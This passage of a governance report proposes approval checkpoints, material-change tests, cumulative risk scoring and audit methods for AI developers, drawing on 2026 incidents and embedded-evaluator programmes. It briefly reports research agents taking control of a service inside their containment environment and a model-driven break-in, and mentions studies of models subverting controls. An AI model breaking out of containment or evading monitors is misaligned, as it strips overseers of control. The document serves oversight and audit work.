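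A launch should require a recorded approval, not just a spoken claim that a reviewer has approved it. Then nobody would need to settle who remembered the conversation correctly. A decision that no review is needed should also be recorded, with a reason and the name of the second-line reviewer who made it. Toner found the discrepancy by asking for proof, and anyone asked to rely on an approval should be able to check it the same way in a few minutes.

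The Indian test also involved a partner, which makes enforcement harder. If a partner runs a developer's model on its own servers, the developer's internal rules cannot stop a launch there. The contract should require the same recorded approval for small trials as for a full release, and the developer should hand over a new version only for the uses the approval covers.

### An inventory and a test for material change

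To find decisions that no trigger covers, a developer needs a list of the ways its staff can change a model's risk. As well as launches and training runs, the list should include research tests, new tools and permissions, system prompts, switched-off safeguards, access for partners, and restarts after an incident. It should name an owner and the checkpoint that applies for each kind of decision.

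The company should build the inventory mainly from the systems that start jobs, grant access and change settings. A questionnaire will miss some decisions, because a team that forgot to ask for a review may also forget to list what it did. Keeping track of models is difficult even in an emergency. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved in the break-in, but it later found another saved copy, which it shut down on 29 July.

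No inventory will be complete, so a decision that fits none of its categories should go to the second line. A reviewer would have one working day to treat it as low-risk, send it to an existing checkpoint or ask for a fuller review. The team would wait for an answer. The second line would then add the new kind of decision to the inventory so that the next team knows what to do.

A material-change test determines whether an earlier approval still applies. The team compares the current model, tools and safeguards with the version that reviewers last fully assessed, and asks four questions:

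- Can the model do something dangerous that it could not do before, or do it much more reliably?
- Can it reach new systems, data, users or other agents?
- Has anyone removed or weakened a safeguard, a monitor or a record of its activity?
- Has an incident or test result contradicted a reason for the earlier approval?

If the answer to any question is yes, the change is material unless a second-line reviewer records why it is not. The restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July would have been material under the fourth question alone, because agents had just taken control of a service inside the environment meant to contain them.

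The reviewer matters because "material" is easy to interpret generously. The EU code leaves that judgement to the developer, but within the company, the team that wants to make the change should not decide alone.

### Ten small updates and a cumulative rule

Yes-or-no questions work less well when each change is slight. Suppose a company scores every update to an internal coding agent from zero to five points, based on how much it adds to the agent's abilities or access or weakens its safeguards. A full review requires at least six points, so no single update can score high enough to need one. Larger changes go straight to review under the four questions above. The team then makes ten small updates in two months.

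| Update | Points | Total since the last full review |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. Let the agent work for longer on each task | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Let it read a second collection of code | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Tell it to ask fewer questions | 2 | 5 |
| 4. Give it access to a shared software service | 2 | 7: full review |
| 5. Train it further on difficult coding tasks | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Let agents leave notes for one another | 2 | 4 |
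| 7. Loosen a filter that causes false alarms | 2 | 6: full review |
| 8. Open it to 500 more employees | 1 | 1 |
| 9. Let it run tests without human approval | 2 | 3 |
| 10. Keep its activity logs for a shorter time | 1 | 4 |

Together, the updates are worth 17 points, nearly three times the threshold, but none is worth more than two. If the company scores each one separately, none gets a full review. Under a cumulative rule, the points add up until a full review resets the total to zero, so the fourth and seventh updates wait for a full review. The last three bring the new total to only four points.

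The company therefore holds two full reviews over ten updates. The reviewers also see the agent's combined state, which matters more than the latest change. At the seventh update, they would assess an agent that works for long periods, uses a shared service and exchanges notes with other agents.

Adding up points can understate the risk when changes reinforce each other. Access to a shared service and a way for agents to communicate may each be fairly harmless, but together they resemble the conditions that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The policy should name some combinations that require a full review whatever the total. It should also keep one total per model rather than per team, so that two teams can't each add five points to the same agent without triggering a review.

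Teams may give their own updates low scores or stop at five points. Second-line staff should rescore a sample without seeing the team's figures. An approval should also expire on its set date, even if the total never reaches six.

### Blocking work that has no recorded approval

A written rule depends on people remembering it, often late at night or close to a deadline. A company can instead enforce some checkpoints through the software that allocates computing power and grants access. To start a test, a researcher would enter an approval number. The software would start the job only if the approval had not expired and listed the same model version, tools, network access and safeguards as the job.

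This would help most when people wrongly believe they have approval, because the software would check for a record instead of relying on anyone's memory. OpenAI showed in July that a narrow version is feasible when it blocked every new launch of ExploitGym within about a day of the alert. A company could use the same kind of block before an incident and lift it only when the test has an approval.

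Such a system can still fail if an engineer gives a risky job the wrong label or runs it on machines the system does not control. It also needs an emergency route, for example to let defenders use a model during an attack. Two people should have to authorise an emergency job, access should end automatically within hours, and the second line should see the reason the next day.

Staff must also be able to stop a job that has started. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, reports that the company's 35-second stop system tracks every research workload in which a model generates output, and halts that output if the system itself fails. A developer that connects such a system to its approval records could automatically stop any job whose approval has expired or no longer matches what the model is doing.

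### Reviewing missed decisions later

Some decisions will still miss every checkpoint, so the company should regularly compare what its models did with what reviewers approved. Anthropic's policy requires a version of this review for decisions to deploy certain models internally that would otherwise go unreported because they fell between two risk reports. In each risk report, Anthropic must explain how it made any such decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since.

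The second part is especially useful because a decision can be sensible on the evidence available at the time and look unsafe three months later. The company should then change the model's access, even if nobody broke a rule. Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those in its previous report. That could reveal that a team switched off a safeguard for a week and then restored it.

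The duty applies only to internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report, which include at least any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A short test of a research model might not count as a deployment. Reports come every three to six months, so a poor decision could remain in effect for half a year before this review. Anthropic's own experts also draft the assessment of its decisions.

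Staff reports can reveal problems sooner. Anthropic gives its board quarterly updates on reports of possible noncompliance, including those it could not substantiate, so directors can notice several similar complaints even if none led to a finding.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September 2026, sets up another kind of later review. OpenAI published it with six reports on unexpected or concerning model behaviour from the previous six months. These reports start from what a model did, so they can reveal a risky decision that nobody recognised as one, but they are less likely to reveal a test that skipped review and happened to go well.

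A developer should therefore search for missing approvals even when nothing has gone wrong. Every month, second-line staff could check the list of jobs, permissions and changed settings against the approval records. For each item without a matching approval, they would decide whether to pause the activity and whether the inventory or a trigger needs to change. If they approve the item afterwards, the record should show the date they did so. Otherwise a late approval, like the one Microsoft said its Indian tests received, could make the checkpoint appear to have worked.

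The company should treat teams that promptly report their own lapses more leniently than teams that conceal them. If it punishes every missed form, researchers will learn to describe their work so that no form is required.

### Whether a rule for everything swamps reviewers

A rule that covers every prompt, permission and test could easily make safety worse. Reviewers who approve hundreds of trivial changes will start to approve them without reading them, and will approve a dangerous change the same way. Researchers may also move their work to places where nobody asks for approval.

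If a company made 2,000 relevant changes a week and a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each, the reviews would take about 667 hours, or the full working week of nearly 17 people. Twenty minutes would still be too short for a thorough review of any change.

Sorting changes by risk greatly reduces the reviewers' workload. Software could log 1,900 of the changes and let them proceed, because they involve weak models or stay within limits that reviewers have already approved. Another 90 would get a 20-minute check, which takes 30 hours, and the remaining ten would get 15 hours each. The total is 180 hours, enough work for four and a half people. The ten riskiest changes would get far more attention than if reviewers treated every change alike.

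A company has to sort work by what could go wrong, not by how familiar the work is. OpenAI's technical report describes the tests behind the Hugging Face incident as "routine testing". If a company had put routine tests in its lowest category, its reviewers would have missed these. Sorting by capability, access and missing safeguards would have put them near the top, because a model with advanced hacking skills was working with its filters off, without monitoring, and with access to a service that other agents shared.

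Reviewers also need to check the changes that the software lets through. If they examined 19 of the 1,900 each week for 13 weeks and found no mistakes in those 247 changes, the error rate could still be about 1.2%, or 23 wrongly sorted changes every week. They would learn more by choosing most of the sample from changes that involve the company's strongest models, where a sorting mistake could do the most harm.

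## Auditing the checkpoints

Second-line staff can compare jobs and permissions with approval records every month, but they helped make many of the decisions they would be checking. Third-line auditors must check whether the whole arrangement works, including the second line's part in it. Gomez and colleagues explain that auditors first judge a control's design effectiveness, meaning how well it would manage the risk if everyone followed it, and then its operational effectiveness, meaning how well it works in practice.

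### Testing the design on a bad decision

An auditor can test a checkpoint's design by applying its written rules to a past decision that went wrong. OpenAI's decision to resume its hacking tests on 7 July 2026 is a good candidate. The auditor would ask whether a restart triggers the checkpoint, whether the evidence pack would have included the May and June alerts, whether the reviewer would have come from outside the research team, and whether the tests would have stayed off if that reviewer had not replied. If any answer is no, the company can fix that gap before the next incident.

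Checkpoints can easily pass a test based on past failures, because a company usually rewrites its rules to prevent the most recent one. The auditor should therefore also ask an engineer who knows the systems well how to get a model to customers without approval, and then check whether any control would prevent it.

A good design is weak evidence of good practice. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a huge data breach in 2017. Investigators found that it had documented risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known security flaws. Boeing had documented procedures for its 737 MAX aircraft, but auditors who examined its operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them. An auditor who read only the documents could have given both companies a good report.

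### Testing real decisions

Gomez and colleagues suggest control tests for each phase of a model's life. The table below adapts the ones most useful for a checkpoint and adds warning signs and possible errors.

| Control test | Warning sign | How the auditor could be misled |
|---|---|---|
| Find cases in which the safety framework halted or materially changed a decision | No such case among many risky decisions | Teams may have fixed the problems before they asked for approval |
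| Search unredacted board and committee minutes for launches that went ahead despite unresolved concerns or dissent | An objection that nobody answered | People may have objected only in private |
| Compare launches with the company's stated numerical limits | A launch above a limit, with no recorded exception | Someone may have raised the limit just before the launch |
| Confirm cryptographically that customers have the model that evaluators tested | A mismatch | The weights may match while the filters or system prompt differ |
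| Search the change history of the training code for undocumented changes | A change that nobody can explain | A documented change can also be dangerous |
| Check that repairs after adversarial testing address the cause, not just the prompts that worked | A reworded attack still succeeds | The auditor may try too few variations |
| Check that incidents led to changes in models, controls or policy | A second incident with the same cause | A low number of incidents may reflect poor detection |

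An executive may have a good reason to overrule a reviewer, so a launch that went ahead despite dissent is not necessarily a failure. The auditor should check whether the executive answered the objection before the launch and whether later evidence supported it. If reviewers objected to twenty launches and none of the objections led to a new test or condition, the review probably has little influence.

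A record with no dissent is more worrying than one with a dozen objections. Staff may agree with every decision, or they may be afraid to disagree, as three dismissed OpenAI researchers said their former colleagues were. The minutes don't show which is true, so the auditor needs to interview staff confidentially.

Gomez and colleagues call interviews, walkthroughs and incident records "operational information", and argue that only this kind of evidence can reveal a gap between documented procedures and what people do. An auditor who cannot get this evidence should tell the board that the audit provides only limited assurance.

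### Audit types and how quickly they go stale

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. The ratings in this table are theirs, and its questions apply their categories to a checkpoint.

| Audit | Question about the checkpoint | How quickly findings go stale | Cost | Disruption to launches | Suitable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
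| Model | Do the capability tests and filters work as the evidence pack describes? | Quickly | High | High | Quarterly or twice a year, where the risk justifies it |
| System | Do access limits, logs, monitoring and shutdown work on live systems? | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium | Continuous automated checks, with yearly audits of the stable parts |
| Governance | Did the right people decide, with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Low | Yearly |

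Although governance audits are cheap and their findings last, Equifax shows why a company should not rely on them alone. A governance audit can establish that the right executive approved a launch based on a filter test, but finding out whether the filter works requires a model audit. Combining all three types of audit costs the most but gives the most durable assurance, because one audit can reveal a weakness that another missed.

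In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. That is slow for AI, because a year after a model audit, the newest models may have used at least four times as much computing power as the audited one.

Auditing everything each quarter would be a poor solution, since one audit can take several weeks and occupy the safety staff preparing the next launch. Gomez and colleagues reserve quarterly audits for fast-moving risks and for periods after a safety incident, an unexpected gain in capability or a crossed threshold. A launch without its required sign-off would justify an unscheduled review. Continuous auditing, in which software checks controls automatically, can cover much of the rest, but people then have to audit the software.

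Changing the audit plan takes far less work than carrying out more audits. Gomez and colleagues consider a yearly plan with periodic updates the minimum for a frontier developer. Their sample plan allots 100 days to auditing tests of dangerous hacking ability, 100 to safety filters and 80 to incident response. Those three audits would take one person more than a working year, so a small team has to choose carefully what to audit.

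The team also needs rare skills. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists, because the company can then show its most sensitive material only to its own auditors.

### How many decisions to sample

Suppose a fraction *p* of a company's decisions bypassed approval, and an auditor picks *n* decisions at random. The chance that all of them went through approval is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one bypass is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5% of decisions bypassed approval, an auditor who samples 59 decisions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bypass.

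If only 1% of decisions bypassed approval, the auditor would need to sample 299 for the same chance of finding one. A sample of 59 can contain no bypasses even when many have occurred. At a company that makes 2,000 relevant changes a week, a bypass rate of 4% would mean 80 unapproved changes a week, and a sample of 59 would still have about a 9% chance of containing none.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bypass in the sample. If the records are so confusing that the auditor notices only half, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 59 falls from 95% to about 78%, and the sample must grow to 119 decisions to restore it. The formula also assumes that the sample is drawn from a large number of decisions. If the company made only 200 decisions and ten bypassed approval, a sample of 59 would have about a 97% chance of including at least one of the ten. If there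 are only a dozen major decisions a year, the auditor should examine them all.

The list the auditor samples from matters even more than the size of the sample. Suppose a company made 1,000 decisions and 50 of them bypassed approval. Its register of approvals contains only the other 950, so an auditor will find no bypasses there, whether they sample 59 entries or read all 950. Within the register *p* is zero, so the formula gives a zero chance of finding a bypass for any *n*.

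The auditor therefore needs a list that exists whether or not anyone asked for approval, such as the computing cluster's job records, the log of access permissions or the history of model versions that customers used. The auditor should extract this list directly from the company's systems, because a team that prepares it may leave something out, even by accident. The auditor then samples the list and looks for an approval matching each sampled item. Sampling the register is still useful for judging the quality of the reviews that took place.

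Random sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous decision. If one decision in 1,000 is disastrous, a sample of 59 has only a 5.9% chance of including it. The auditor should examine every decision in the highest risk category and sample the rest.

### Compliance reviews and embedded assessors

About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures. This review is one of the closest existing equivalents to an audit of a checkpoint. It could reveal a missing approval, but probably not if the reviewer started from Anthropic's own file of approvals.

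Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance can reveal violations that don't appear in the paperwork. But a quarter without reports could mean either that nobody broke the rules or that staff didn't trust the channel. An auditor could help the board interpret a lack of reports by anonymously surveying staff about whether they know the channel exists and would use it.

Outside evaluators have usually tested models rather than the decisions about them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss weaknesses in the procedures around it, such as monitoring that misses some deployments. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report also used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began placing outside assessors in their offices.

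Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

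METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The second finding is valuable for a checkpoint because it raises doubt about whether the trigger worked. However, the review came 113 days after the date of the models it covered, which is slightly longer than the typical gap between major releases.

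METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

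OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects quotations that show how the scope of their work varies. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject | Important limit |
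|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI must formally confirm what employees tell them before they publish it, unless they can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a test of its monitors to follow | The first phase covers only that run |
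| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks; Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is closer to second-line support than to independent assurance, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. The rule on what employees tell Apollo is a bigger problem, because interviews are among the best ways to learn that people ignore a procedure, and the rule gives OpenAI some control over whether the public hears about it. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, so readers at least know where to be suspicious.

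Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

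Other developers should copy two of Transluce's terms with OpenAI. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, so management cannot remove unwelcome details before the directors see them. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends.

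The companies still have considerable power over the people who evaluate them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and had sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems evaluators find before the findings are published. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it needs a firm time limit. Otherwise, a company could launch a model before the public learns what the evaluators found.

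None of OpenAI's four assessors makes release approvals a main focus, so its board would still need an internal auditor, or an outsider with a broader remit, to examine those approvals.

### Evidence on the model and on internal audit

Schuett reports that most listed companies have implemented the three lines model, especially in finance. Like the IIA survey, this shows that companies find the model acceptable or feel they should have it, but not whether it reduces risk. Wide adoption also makes it harder to get good evidence on whether the model reduces risk, because few comparable companies lack it.

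The evidence for internal audit is better. Schuett cites studies that link it to stronger internal controls, better fraud prevention, better financial performance and lower perceived risk. Another study found that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. This result is the closest to a checkpoint's purpose, since both depend on access limits and accurate logs.

Auditing can be linked to good results because well-run companies also pay for good auditors. Audits may also lower perceived risk without changing real risk. Fraud and accounting errors are common enough for researchers to count, unlike catastrophes caused by AI. A good audit team at an AI developer would therefore probably find missing approvals and broken controls, but it is much less certain that it would prevent a rare disaster.

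### Criticisms of the three lines model

When several people are in charge of a decision, there is a serious risk that nobody takes responsibility for it. Naming one owner for each decision reduces that risk. The auditor can test whether this has worked by asking the owner, the reviewer and the executive separately who was responsible for a recent launch. If they give different names, responsibility is still unclear, even if the role chart names one owner.

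The second line's lack of independence is harder to fix. Direct access to the board helps, as does letting the board decide the chief risk officer's pay and dismissal, but reviewers will still want to get along with the teams they see every day. Internal auditors face similar pressure, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture them. A board should therefore occasionally bring in outsiders to repeat some of the auditors' work.

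Critics also worry that three lines create false security, because directors may assume that each line would catch what the others miss. That would be true only if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each line misses a serious flaw 20% of the time. All three miss it in 0.8% of cases if their mistakes are independent, but they may all miss it in nearly 20% if they rely on the same faulty test. The remedy is to give the lines different evidence. For example, the second line could run tests that the first has never seen, and the auditor could work from raw system logs.

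Approval can also be reduced to completing forms to satisfy an auditor. More auditing can make this worse, since a team that expects auditors to inspect its paperwork will put its effort into the paperwork. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. Auditors should therefore spend less time checking whether forms are complete and more time checking whether the review changed anything.

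None of these replies fully refutes the criticisms. They are reasons to use the three-lines model to assign work, and to doubt any claim that a company is safe because it has three lines.

### A checkpoint that has never stopped anything

A company may report that its checkpoint has reviewed every launch and never refused one. The teams may have prepared so well that no refusal was necessary, or the reviewers may approve everything. Suppose a working checkpoint refuses 10% of proposals. It would still approve twelve in a row about 28% of the time, so twelve straight approvals are only weak evidence that the reviewers approve everything. It would approve thirty in a row only about 4% of the time, so thirty straight approvals are much stronger evidence.

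Even thirty approvals would reveal little if teams routinely fix problems or withdraw weak proposals before the formal decision. The auditor should therefore look for changes caused by the review, such as a proposal the team withdrew after a reviewer's questions, a test the reviewer added, or a permission the team removed between the first draft and the final pack. If thirty launches show no such change, the checkpoint probably has very little effect.

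The auditor can also test the reviewers directly. With the board's permission, the auditor could give them ten old evidence packs, some with a serious flaw planted in them, such as results from the wrong model version. Reviewers should know that such exercises take place, and no real launch should depend on one. If the reviewers miss most of the flaws, the board has good reason to distrust their past approvals.

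A refusal doesn't prove that reviewers can stop important work, because they may block a minor feature and approve everything the chief executive cares about. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 is good evidence that its leaders will stop valuable work after a serious incident, but much weaker evidence that a reviewer could have stopped the same work a month earlier.
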